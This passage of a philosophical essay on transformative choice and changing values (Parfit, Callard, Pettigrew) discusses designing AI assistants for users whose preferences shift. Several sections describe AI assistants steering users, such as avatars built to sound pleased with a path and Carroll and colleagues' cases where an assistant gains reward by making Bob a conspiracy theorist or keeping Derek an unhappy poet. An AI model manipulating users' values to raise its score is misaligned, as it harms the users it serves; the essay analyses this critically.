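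Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes opting, which is facing a big decision knowingly, from converting and drifting. A person who drifts makes a series of small decisions without noticing that together they amount to a big one. She advises people who cannot choose rationally to choose reasonably, by making the break with their old life less sharp and keeping a way back. For example, a couple can live together before they marry. This is good advice for marriage and emigration, but it doesn't help much with a first child.

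In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) doubts that Paul or Ullmann-Margalit has found a real threat to rational choice, partly because she thinks few experiences are as unknowable as Paul's argument requires. She is more interested in choices that change a person simply by being made. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to volunteer in a war zone may become someone different when she commits herself, before she treats a single patient. In Chang's view, such a commitment can create new reasons, so people can change themselves without waiting for an experience to change them.

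Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) gives the most convincing account of how people come to value new things over time. Someone who signs up for a wine-tasting course may not yet see what an expert sees in wine, but she vaguely senses that there is something worth appreciating and wants to appreciate it better. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they are provisional and point towards a value she does not yet fully grasp. She can act rationally on them without knowing what it will be like to be a connoisseur.

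This account applies only if the person already has some sense of the value and knows that this sense is incomplete. She must also want to acquire the value and work towards it, which takes time. A student who takes the wine course only to impress her boss is not aspiring to appreciate wine, even if she comes to love it. Someone who suddenly develops a passion for wine after a head injury isn't either.

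When these conditions hold, the earlier and later selves conflict much less, because the later self has the values the earlier one was trying to acquire. Callard thinks this often happens with parenthood too. Many people spend years thinking and learning about children, so the moment of decision is "embedded in a longer transformative journey".

But the contentedly childless person in the table has no such aspiration, and Callard's account gives them no reason to form one. The conditions also don't ensure that the new values are good. A cult recruiter can give someone an attractive glimpse of the cult, and that person can then work sincerely towards its values.

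### Talking to yourself in thirty years

If people can't imagine a future life, perhaps a machine could show it to them. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tested this on 192 Americans aged 18 to 28. Each participant named an important decision for the coming year and two options, such as medical school or law school. Most of the decisions were about education, work or moving, and only six were about relationships or family.

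The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 37 to 40 people. The control group thought about the decision in their usual way. The others talked for about seven to ten minutes with one or more avatars of themselves thirty years older, each presented as having taken a particular path. The avatars had the participant's aged face and cloned voice, and a language model generated their words. One group talked only with the avatar for option A, another only with the avatar for option B, and a third with both. The last group talked with both and with an avatar for a third option, which the system had devised from the participant's goals and values. For someone torn between becoming a doctor and an engineer, the third avatar might be a professor of bioengineering.

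| Avatars | Change in decision | Avatar group | Control group | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and a new option | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

The evidence that a single avatar persuaded people is weaker than it looks. If the percentages cover everyone in each group, the first row compares seven people out of 38 with three out of 37. The standard two-sided version of the researchers' test then gives a p-value of about 0.3, and the evidence in the second row is nearly as weak. The results for two and three avatars are stronger. But nobody suggested a new option to the control group, so some people in the avatar groups may have chosen the new option because it was a good idea, regardless of whether an avatar presented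 it. The study also measured only what people intended to do. The avatars did not reduce participants' inner conflict about the decision or strengthen their sense of control significantly more than ordinary reflection did.

A conversation like this can tell someone about an option they had overlooked, but not what living it would be like, because the avatar has not lived it. A language model wrote the avatar's memories from the participant's own hopes, and the researchers instructed it to show how each choice could turn out well. A friend who regrets law school can say so, whereas these avatars were designed to sound pleased with the path they represented. If a third of the participants changed their minds after hearing two such accounts, the avatars probably steered them more than they informed them. An avatar would be more informative if its story came from people who had made the same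 choice and included disappointments as often as they really occur. Even then, its account would reflect the values of someone the choice had already changed.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues recognise the danger. They describe a careers service that has deals with certain employers and shows users vivid future selves working for those employers. They recommend that such systems present several futures by default and tell users that none of them is a prediction.

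### When an assistant changes its user

Suppose an app offers to make shy people outgoing through months of daily conversation. Its users may not know what they are agreeing to. Medical ethicists are debating the same problem with psychedelic-assisted therapy, which can change a patient's values. Some doubt that patients can give informed consent to it, while others think a more thorough consent process would be enough. Villiger notes that psychotherapy can also change what people value, but usually does so slowly. That gives a patient time to notice the change and stop. An app could also work gradually and ask its users every few weeks whether they want to continue.

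However, the app will already have changed the person who answers each time, and they may be as enthusiastic as the vampires. Their satisfaction would be real, but the change might have produced it, as it did when the assistant soothed Alice's worries about her health. Paul and Cass Sunstein have raised the same problem for governments that nudge people.

An assistant designed to always protect its users' current values would discourage the wine student from taking the course and would never mention poetry to a teenager who finds it boring. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when people autonomously choose a transformative experience to find out who they will become. An assistant could violate that duty by talking a user out of such a choice.

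Developers could use Callard's more specific conditions to check whether the user had some idea of the new value before the assistant began promoting it, whether she wants to acquire it, and whether she is doing any of the work herself. A user who asks for help learning to enjoy opera meets these conditions. Someone whose playlist gradually fills with opera because it is cheap to license is drifting, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, even if she ends up with the same taste.

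## Parfit's Russian nobleman and the authority of past and future aims

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me." If he loses them, he wants her to think that he no longer exists, and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self.

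In middle age, the nobleman makes the request his wife promised to refuse. He is calm and well informed, and he tells her that he releases her from her promise. She is now in the same position as Alice's assistant, which received a request it had a standing instruction to refuse.

### Whom did she promise?

Normally, the person to whom we made a promise can release us from it, whatever we promised. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. Someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes may still refuse when the friend begs for one, but only because addiction clouds the friend's judgement. Alice's judgement may be similarly clouded if she asks for her burger at the end of a bad day. Nothing clouds the nobleman's judgement, so if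 his wife thinks that he can't release her, Parfit argues, she must think that he is in some sense not the man to whom she made the promise.

Parfit's theory of persons allows her to think this. He holds that a person's survival over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, with no deeper fact behind it. Psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, vary in strength, and when they have become weak we can speak of an earlier and a later self. If the wife feels that the young man she loved and married is gone, nobody is left who could release her from her promise, just as nobody can release us from a promise to a dead friend to look after his children. Parfit finds her view natural and plausible but does not claim that she must take it, and he says there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins.

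Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts these assumptions for the sake of argument and finds that they cause problems for the young man too. On Parfit's view, people can bind only themselves by a promise. If the heir is a different self, the young man has signed away somebody else's inheritance. He has to count the heir as himself when giving away the land, but as another man when it comes to the promise. If those twenty years or so have also made the wife a new self, she is not the one who promised. Beck adds that if the young man is as good as dead, she is his widow, and the document requires the consent of a wife.

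Beck's most serious objection is that some connections always remain. The husband lost his socialism, but he kept many of his memories and much of his character, and she made her promise to the whole man. He should therefore keep some power to release her, just as she keeps some obligation. Beck writes that whether the two cancel out "is anybody's guess". A theory on which everything is a matter of degree cannot give her the yes-or-no answer that the document requires.

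It is also hard to separate the authority of the promise from the merits of the cause it serves. Suppose the young man had been a reactionary who made his wife promise never to let him give land to the peasants, and that he became a socialist at fifty. Parfit's remarks about selves apply equally to this case. Anyone who thinks she should keep her promise to the young socialist but break her promise to the young reactionary is relying on the merits of the gift. The peasants' need then accounts for much of that judgment, and it would be a reason to refuse her husband in the original case even if she had promised nothing.

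Viganò (2023) argues in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* that people should protect whatever their later selves will need no matter what they come to value, such as health, education and an income. A young athlete may train for a professional career, but she should also get an education that would let her do something else. By this standard, the nobleman could give away his estates if he kept enough to live on and to start again. But Viganò also thinks that a later self whose core principles have changed should be free to abandon the earlier self's plans, and the nobleman extracted the promise to prevent this.

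### Acting for the present and acting for a whole life

Parfit uses cases of changing values to compare two theories of what people have reason to do. On the self-interest theory, people have most reason to do whatever would make their own lives go best as a whole, counting every part of their future equally. On the present-aim theory, they have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the aims they have when they act.

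Suppose the young man's wish to give the land away has a strength of 10 and will last five years, and his later wish to keep it will have a strength of 4 and last forty. On one version of the self-interest theory, a wish's weight is its strength times its duration, so he should keep the land, by 160 to 50. On the simplest version of the present-aim theory, he should give it away at twenty-five and try to get it back at fifty.

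The best argument for the self-interest theory is that the reasons a person will have later also count now. The young man can foresee that at fifty he will have reasons to want the estates, so it seems arbitrary to ignore those reasons just because he doesn't feel their force yet. Most people think this way about pain. It would be foolish to refuse to see a dentist because the toothache would not start until next month.

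Parfit's main reply is that the self-interest theory makes reasons relative to persons but not to times. A believer in impartial benevolence might ask the nobleman why his own happiness should matter more to him than a peasant's. A defender of the self-interest theory would answer that the question is what is rational for him. But then a present-aim theorist can say that the question is what is rational for him now. If a reason can apply to one person without applying to everyone, it can also apply to a person at one time without applying to that person at all times. Parfit quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams: "The correct perspective on one's life is from now." Even someone who considers their whole life does so at a particular moment, with the values they hold then.

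The reply is most convincing for ideals. Parfit takes an example from Thomas Nagel about a young man who values spontaneity, risk and strong emotions but expects to value security, wealth and status in twenty years. On the self-interest theory, he should hesitate to sign a petition that might embarrass him when he is older and conservative. This reasoning treats his ideals as mere preferences. People can sensibly plan for a change in their taste in food, but nobody can give equal weight to values they believe in and values they consider worthless.

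The young nobleman might reply that it is arrogant to assume his present values are the right ones. Parfit takes this worry seriously but points out that it proves too much. If it is arrogant for the nobleman to trust his present values over his later ones, it is also arrogant to trust them over the values of other people who are just as likely to be right. To be modest, he would have to consult the peasants as well as his older self.

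The self-interest theory also implies that generosity is irrational whenever it leaves the giver worse off, as the nobleman's gift probably will. Parfit describes someone who chooses a painful death to save several other people, and who would otherwise have had a good life without remorse. Parfit sees nothing irrational in the choice, because caring about other people's survival is no less rational than caring about one's own.

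The present-aim theory's own problem is that its simplest version permits almost any aim. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future normally, except that he is indifferent to what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. The simplest version counts this choice as rational because it fulfils his present aims. Parfit therefore prefers a critical version, on which some aims are irrational and others may be required. It can require people to care equally about all parts of their future, without requiring this to be their dominant concern. That resolves both the toothache case and the Tuesday case. But someone must still decide which aims are irrational, and neither socialism nor attachment to a family estate is an obvious candidate.

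I think Parfit wins the argument about ideals, but that does little to help the wife decide what to do. On the present-aim theory, the young man was rational to bind himself, and the older man is rational to try to get free. Both theories are about a person's own reasons for acting, while she is a third party whom his younger and older selves have each asked for help. She can at least consult her own present aims, which include loyalty to the man she married. An assistant's designers have to decide which aims it will serve when a user's earlier and later aims conflict.

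### Wishes that have lapsed

So far the conflict has been between present and future aims. By the time the nobleman asks for his land back, he is no longer a socialist, and his past wishes raise a separate problem.

Many wishes are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want to swim only if I still feel like it then. Parfit points out that other wishes have no such condition. Someone who meets a stranger on a train and hears about her hopes may strongly want her to succeed, while knowing that the feeling will fade and they will never meet again.

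Parfit uses himself as an example. From age 7 to 24, he wanted most of all to be a poet, even if he later came to prefer another career. He then lost the desire, although he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile. Most people would find it hard to believe that he now has a strong reason to write poems. Yet if all of a person's desires count equally whenever they occur, his seventeen years of wanting to be a poet should count for a great deal.

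A defender of the self-interest theory who wants to ignore past desires has to give up the principle that the timing of a desire doesn't matter. That makes it harder to explain why future desires should count in full, since the person doesn't have those now either. Viganò reports that in 2003 the philosopher Krister Bykvist gave past preferences weight only if the person's present preferences support them. On that view, neither the poems nor the nobleman's socialism carries any weight for the older man.

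Some lapsed wishes are harder to dismiss. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and then losing interest. If he dies and a flood later destroys the city, it seems defensible to say that his life went less well than people had thought, because his life's work was in vain. People who deny this seem to assume that nothing can be bad for someone unless it affects their experience. The flood would not make life go worse for someone who merely hoped that Venice would survive and never worked to save it, at least on the view that only desires about one's own life affect how well it goes.

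The philosopher Dale Dorsey goes further. According to Viganò, Dorsey holds that completing a project benefits the past self who valued it, even if the present self no longer does. Prudence can therefore require people to finish projects they would rather abandon, if the benefit to their other selves outweighs the burden on their present self. Viganò objects that this is very demanding and could alienate people from their current projects. Dorsey accepts that it is demanding but replies that prudence is not the only source of reasons, so people may sometimes be justified in ignoring it.

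A promise differs from a hope or a project because it involves another person. The wife gave her word, and the young man may have relied on it when he decided that he needed no further safeguards. His wish was also unconditional, since he made the arrangement specifically in case he changed his mind. These features give his wish a stronger claim than Parfit's boyhood ambition. But Parfit lost his ambition without changing his opinion of poetry, whereas the nobleman now rejects the ideal his wish depended on. Parfit thinks that people can normally ignore a desire they lost in this second way, unless they regard their change of mind as a corruption.

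The young man tried to settle that question in advance by calling any loss of his ideals corruption. This ignores the possibility that his older self has learned something. Suppose the older man has seen neighbouring villages receive land without tools or seed and go hungry. His wife could then ask what the young man would have wanted had he known this, and she might consent to revoking the document out of loyalty to the young man. If the older man has only grown fond of his income, her answer to the same question would give her a reason to refuse.

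### Asking the people one might become

Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) asks how a person would evaluate each life they might lead while living it, rather than whether their earlier or later self has authority. On this view, someone who is contentedly childless but would rate their life even higher as a parent should have a child. Their present opinion of parenthood doesn't count, because they are not living as a parent when they form it.

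This is attractive because it lets people judge the lives they have to live. But it works only if they are good judges. A contented landowner would rate his life highly, and so would a vampire. The young Russian could accept both forecasts and still say that the landowner's approval is part of what he fears. And if someone else can shape the judge, they can easily arrange a high score, as the assistant that soothed Alice could.

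### The reluctant poet

Trusting the person who makes the original wish can go just as badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example to a man called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

Once Derek is a poet, his payoff is −10 at every step by the preferences he then has. Suppose his ambitious earlier self would have scored each of those steps at +5, a figure added here for illustration. Over twenty steps, the total is +100 by his original preferences and −200 by his later ones. An assistant that scores everything by Derek's original preferences, which Carroll and colleagues call the initial-reward objective, will make him a poet and then keep encouraging him to remain one. They point out that this assistant would act the same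 way no matter how miserable he later became.

The example shows that such a conflict is possible, not that it is common, since its payoffs are stipulated. It also differs from Parfit's version. Parfit's ambition faded while he was doing other things, so honouring it would mean acting on a wish he no longer had. Derek still has his ambition when the assistant acts on it, and he loses it because it is fulfilled. He had accepted that he might be unhappy as a poet, which is compatible with still wanting to be one, but he had not agreed to go on writing after he stopped wanting to.

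Leaving Derek alone avoids the misery, and Carroll and colleagues consider it the acceptable choice here. But he then never attempts what he cared about most. An assistant could instead help him write for a few months and then let him decide whether to continue. This would respect his ambition without binding him to it for life, although at some point the assistant would have to stop acting on the original Derek's wishes.

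### A wife who changes her husband's mind

The nobleman's case gives an assistant's designers several reasons to honour an earlier wish. He foresaw the later request, asked for it to be refused and explained why, and other people stood to benefit. Alice's instruction has all of these features except the benefit to others. The reasons against honouring the earlier wish are that the later person is thinking clearly, has to live with the result, and may have learned something. Holding someone to a wish is also a heavier burden in some cases than in others, since the nobleman loses his land once while Derek would lose day after day.

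In Parfit's story, the wife has nothing to do with her husband's change of mind. Suppose instead that she likes the estate and spends twenty years gradually persuading him that peasants are better off under a kind landlord. He then asks her to revoke the document, sincerely and with a clear head. She could hardly defend herself by saying that he had released her from her promise, because she worked to bring that release about. Her role in changing his mind counts against her, and Parfit's question about whether he is still the same man hardly matters here.

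She could also have interfered in the opposite direction, by hiding every newspaper that might have shaken his socialism. He would then never have asked for the land back, and she could have learned little from his loyalty to his old ideals about whether they deserved it. An assistant that talks to its user every day could interfere in either direction, even if no one intended it to.

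## Pettigrew's weighted average of a person's selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and argues that people should choose the option with the highest weighted average of their selves' evaluations. The nobleman's wife had to side with either her husband as he was or the man he had become, but Pettigrew would count both. He wrote the book after struggling for over ten years to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued.

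Suppose a woman without children rates her present life at 10 and life as a parent at 4. If she became a parent, she would rate parenthood at 12. Under Pettigrew's rule, only the selves who would live a life score it. If she stays childless, her values stay the same, so her present and later selves both give that life 10. If she becomes a parent, her present self gives that life 4 and her later self gives it 12, which averages 8 if they have equal weight. She should therefore stay childless unless her present self has less than a quarter of the weight. How she would rate childlessness if she were a parent doesn't count, because she is never a parent in a childless life.

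Pettigrew calls the 10, 4 and 12 local utilities, which express what she values at one time. The averages are global utilities, and she should use them to decide because they also take account of what she values at other times.

### Three simpler answers

Some changes in what people want don't require averaging. Pettigrew imagines preferring lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend asks him on Monday what to bring on Friday, he should say chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating equally all week, but gets it from different flavors on different days. One could try to explain every change of values this way, much as Stigler and Becker explained changes in taste. The value of a life would then be the sum of the values of its moments, each judged by what the person wants at that moment.

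On this view the woman should have a child because 12 is more than 10, however far parenthood would take her from everything she cares about now. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one were ready to drop it whenever other values would be better satisfied. Adding up satisfaction moment by moment also misjudges long projects. He describes a writer who badly wants to have written a novel, gets little from the writing itself, and will stop caring about the achievement once the book is out. She never gets what she wants while she still wants it, yet it is hardly irrational for her to write the novel.

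Another answer relies on higher-order preferences. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, takes everything seriously but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He knows that spending time with his friend Gail would have that effect, so he should see more of her. But higher-order preferences can change too. Someone may be content with not wanting children now, and later be equally content with having become a devoted parent. The same conflict then arises between their higher-order preferences, and appealing to a third level may only repeat it. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher-order preference should always take priority. A man who enjoys reality television and wishes he enjoyed Handel could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

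The third answer is that one utility function is objectively correct. On this view, a woman who loses interest in playing in a band and wants to study physics instead has changed her mind about how much each life is worth, which is a matter of fact. She can act on her present beliefs, provided they take proper account of what she expects to believe later. This doesn't always mean adopting the later belief. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space, but this is no reason to believe it now.

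Pettigrew finds this answer elegant but implausible, because it requires so many facts about objective value. Most people agree that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but far fewer would say that physics is objectively better than music, or that there is a fact about exactly how much better.

Pettigrew averages a person's utilities but not their probabilities because he thinks fairness applies differently to values and beliefs. Suppose one member of a group has to decide for everyone. If she listens to what the others believe, updates her own beliefs and acts on the result, the others can't accuse her of unfairness, since they were all trying to find the same truth. But they can accuse her of it if she listens to what they value and then acts only on her own values. Pettigrew thinks a person's other selves would have the same complaint, so the present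 self should use its own beliefs but the values of all the selves.

### Why he averages utilities and not rankings

It would be simpler to ask each self only for a ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. No individual may dictate every result. And the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how its members rank those two. Pettigrew is willing to give up the last condition, but he has a more basic objection to rankings, which is that they omit how strongly anyone feels. He gives an example with two groups of three voters:

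| | Ratings of option A | Ratings of option B |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 10, 4, 7 (average 7) | 1, 5, 3 (average 3) |
| Second group | 5, 1, 6 (average 4) | 4, 10, 4 (average 6) |

In both groups, two voters prefer A and one prefers B. A method that used only rankings would have to give both groups the same answer, even though the voter who prefers B in the second group cares far more than the other two. For the woman deciding whether to have a child, rankings would produce a tie if she came to prefer parenthood once she was a parent.

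The stage at which the averaging happens also matters. Pettigrew imagines two friends, Maura and Noni, who could stay at home, which both rate at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. The film is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would rate the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75% sure it is the biography. Her expected utility is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75% sure it is the drama, so her expected utility is also 1. Both therefore want to go. Yet whichever film it is, one of them will rate it at 3 and the other at −5, an average of −1.

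Pettigrew accepts the −1. He considers the friends' agreement superficial because their reasons contradict each other, and he thinks a group should combine its members' reasons before drawing a conclusion. The drawback, which the philosopher Matthias Hild pointed out, is that the result can depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. If the friends list "seeing *Washington*" as a single outcome, both give it 1 and the average favours going. If they list the two possible films separately, it favours staying at home. In a similar example, not adopting a child scores 1, while adopting scores 2 if Pettigrew ignores whether the child will be an introvert or an extrovert, and 0 if he includes it.

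His remedy is to describe outcomes in so much detail that none of the person's selves would change a rating after learning more. This removes the ambiguity in principle, but the woman would have to list everything she might ever care about as a parent, and some of it may not have occurred to her.

The full rule gives an act a the value

V(a) = Σ p(s given a) · [α₁ · U₁(a and s) + α₂ · U₂(a and s) + …]

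Here s is one way her life could go, including how her values would develop, and p is the probability she now gives s if she chooses a. U₁, U₂ and so on are her selves' local utilities in that life, and the weights α₁, α₂ and so on add up to 1. Suppose she thinks there is only a 50% chance that parenthood would change her values, and that otherwise she would go on rating it at 4. With equal weights, parenthood is then worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.

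Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a group's evaluation should be no further from its members' evaluations than necessary. If her selves rate parenthood at 4 and 12, a joint rating of 14 is needlessly far from both, since 12 would be closer to each. Between 4 and 12, moving the joint rating closer to one self's rating moves it away from the other's. He proves the corresponding result for many options at once, using ordinary straight-line distance. The argument rules out everything except weighted averages, but it doesn't determine the weights.

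### Putting two selves on one scale

Suppose the parent had expressed the same values on a scale with numbers twice as large. She would rate parenthood at 24 instead of 12, and the average would be 14. The verdict would flip, and the woman should have the child, even though nobody's values had changed.

We can't tell from the parent's own choices which number is right. The usual way to measure utility, due to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. Suppose we assign 0 to someone's worst outcome and 1 to their best. Another outcome has a utility of 0.7 if they are indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. But 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the numbers on a thermometer for the freezing and boiling points of water. Any other pair would represent the same preferences, as long as the best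 outcome gets the higher number.

The zero point matters as much as the size of the units. If we add 10 to all the parent's ratings, her rating of parenthood becomes 22, and parenthood again scores higher, by 13 to 10. The addition raises only parenthood's score because the parent exists only if the woman has a child. If the parent existed whichever option the woman chose, both options would gain equally and the addition would be harmless.

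Pettigrew rejects several ways of finding a common scale. One is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. On that scale, a man who kept imagining more horrible tortures would raise the utility of a lemon ice cream, because each new worst outcome would become the 0 and the outcomes between it and the best would move up. Harsanyi suggested comparing lives by imagining being each person who lives them, but Paul argues that people cannot do this for a self that a transformative experience would create.

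A more promising idea, adapted from the philosopher Jacob Ross, is to look for things whose value has stayed the same. A new parent may like chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as before. However, the outcomes she rates are whole lives, and her ratings of those have changed because they also include a child or the lack of one. The difference in value between a life with chocolate and the same life with vanilla has stayed constant. This difference can be used to match the size of the units on her old and new scales, but not their zero points.

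Pettigrew's own solution, which he calls matching intervals, compares a change over time with a gap between two outcomes at one time. Suppose that before having a child, the woman would have rated a childless life at 18 with her dream job and 10 without it. As a parent, she judges that the value she gives parenthood has risen by as much as the job would once have added, which is 8 points, from 4 to 12. She also judges that the value she gives childlessness has fallen by as much as it used to exceed parenthood, which is 6 points, from 10 to 4. Two such judgements fix both the units and the zero, and they rule out 24.

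Pettigrew considers it reasonable to expect people to make these comparisons. But only the parent can make them from experience, after the decision has been made. Beforehand, the woman has to guess, or ask parents who must remember how strongly they once felt about other things. Projection bias makes such guesses unreliable, but she may not need a precise number. With equal weights, parenthood scores higher only if her later self would rate it above 16, so she can decide without knowing whether the right number is 11 or 13.

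### How much each self should count

Pettigrew thinks that rationality alone leaves the weights almost entirely open, but that some choices are more reasonable than others. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, he compares the present self to someone who holds power for a while on behalf of a group and then hands it on. Such a person owes something to those the decision will affect, so future selves must get some weight. The present self may be permitted to give its own values slightly more weight.

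Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains that Pettigrew borrows Parfit's idea that psychological connections come in degrees, and recommends giving more weight to selves whose outlook is closer to the present one. This keeps people from abandoning their values as soon as others would be easier to satisfy. Past selves have a claim if the person now justly benefits from sacrifices they made. For example, a woman's younger self would have a claim if she gave up her evenings and holidays to pay for the education the woman now enjoys. Parfit's boyhood wish to be a poet would not gain a claim merely from having lasted seventeen years.

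Burri's main objection is that Pettigrew's account offers little guidance. In one of his examples, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do so now, but he knows that once retired he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign, because he is closer to his present self than to his retired one. Burri reverses the case with Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but knows that she will later prefer to give to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits.

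Anyone who objects to that is probably reacting to how the selves are portrayed rather than how close they are, just as sympathy for the nobleman's promise depends partly on sympathy for the peasants. Burri notes that Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this by giving morally better values more weight. But if the theory can justify either verdict with suitable weights, whoever chooses the weights still has to make the hard part of the decision. Burri still recommends the book because she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

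### Weights that move with the present

If the weights depend on closeness to the present self, they change as time passes. Carroll and colleagues object that even reasonable weights could then lead to inconsistent plans. Adding some numbers to the example of Fernando's pension shows how. Suppose his younger self values giving at 10 and keeping the money at 4, while his retired self values giving at 2 and keeping the money at 10. Whichever self is deciding gives itself a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3.

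| | Giving | Keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Decided when young | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 |
| Decided when retired | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2 |

Taking his other selves into account reduces Fernando's conflict but does not remove it. Without a binding agreement, he would still plan to give and then change his mind, even though he had foreseen all of this. If the pension company charged one fee to join the scheme and another to leave it, he would willingly pay both and end up where he started. Strotz's savers had the same problem.

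Pettigrew replies to worries of this kind that being exploitable doesn't make a person irrational. That seems right for Fernando, who has changed, and who gives some weight to his other self's preferences in each decision. It is less reassuring for someone designing an assistant, which would have to help him join the scheme and later help him leave. The designer could fix one set of weights permanently, and any fixed set would give Fernando the same answer at both ages. But his younger and retired selves would each want the 0.7 weight, so the designer would have to take a side in the dispute that the average was supposed to settle.

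Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a person's weights can be separated cleanly from their utilities. If someone already cares about what they will want later, their present ranking should reflect it. The philosopher Sarah Moss put this challenge to Pettigrew, who answers by distinguishing local from global utilities. How much a woman choosing a career values self-direction now is a separate question from how much she should defer to the different values she would acquire as a police officer.

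The distinction makes sense but is hard to measure, because neither a survey answer nor a click shows which kind of utility it reflects. Suppose the childless woman's local utility for parenthood is 0, but when asked to rate it, she gives a third of the weight to the parent she might become and says 4. An assistant that treats the 4 as a local utility and averages it with the parent's 12 gets 8. The correct average, of 0 and 12, is 6. The assistant's figure is too high because it counts the later self twice.

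Carroll and colleagues report that Paul was still unconvinced by Pettigrew's framework in 2022. They themselves think it makes significant progress.

### Outnumbering the original self

So far, the woman has had one present self and one later self. Suppose instead that we divide the rest of her life into ten equal periods, each with its own self, and give every self the same weight. Every self before the child arrives rates a life that includes parenthood at 4, and every self afterwards rates it at 12. A childless life still scores 10.

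| Periods before the child arrives | Average for the life with a child | Compared with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | Wins |
| 2 | 10.4 | Wins |
| 3 | 9.6 | Loses |
| 5 | 8.0 | Loses |

Only the date differs between the rows. If the child arrives early enough, the selves who are glad to have it outnumber those who didn't want it. This result has some merit, because an early change gives her more years of a life she will be glad to have. But the same arithmetic applies to any change that leaves a person pleased with it, including one that somebody else engineered. If an assistant is scored by this average and can cause such a change, it scores highest by causing it early.

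Carroll and colleagues show the same incentive in a system that scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. In their example, an assistant can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original standards, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further exposure is worth 100 by his new standards. The total score is therefore positive from the third step onwards. They also prove that, in simple cases where a person can change once and never change back, the system scores highest over a long enough period by causing the change, provided the changed person could be kept more satisfied on average than the original person ever could. In Pettigrew's average, each self judges the whole life and not just its own moment, but in both cases the changed selves outweigh the original ones because there are more of them.

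Giving less weight to distant selves helps only while there are few of them. Suppose each changed self counts a quarter as much as an original one, and the child arrives after one period. Over ten periods, the life with a child scores about 9.5, which is lower than the life without one. Over twenty, it scores about 10.6, which is higher, because there are nineteen changed selves rather than nine.

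A designer could prevent this by reserving a fixed share of the weight for the selves who exist before the assistant intervenes. If those selves together always had 30%, parenthood would score 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 12 = 9.6, however many later selves there were. But an influencer can also make the later selves more enthusiastic. If they rated parenthood at 20, it would score 15.2. The common scale offers little protection, because the changed person makes the matching judgements that place the 20 on it.

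Pettigrew briefly considers a related trick with rankings. A self that wanted to be a police officer could improve its chances by learning to dislike its second choice, which the other selves favour. He remarks that such "preference-management" isn't obviously possible. It is probably difficult for someone to do alone, but an assistant that talks to them every day has more opportunity to change their preferences.

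Pettigrew uses two considerations to set the weights, closeness and past sacrifice, and neither depends on who caused a change or how. As Burri observes, other considerations can be added, so a designer could give little or no weight to selves produced by manipulation. The designer would then need a separate account of which influences count as manipulation. Pettigrew later proposed a test for influence by other people, based on whether the person influenced would approve of it both before and after.

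## Nudges that people approve of only afterwards

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people towards one option without removing the others or making them much harder to choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A library cafeteria nudges its customers if it lists salads at the top of its menu, and an employer nudges staff by enrolling them in a pension scheme they are free to leave. A heavy tax on chips is not a nudge, because it makes chips much harder to choose.

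In Thaler and Sunstein's libertarian paternalism, a planner tries to improve people's lives but leaves them free to choose something else. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which finds the best route to a destination the driver has picked. This is paternalism about means, whereas a paternalist about ends would also pick the destination.

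### The test and its conditions

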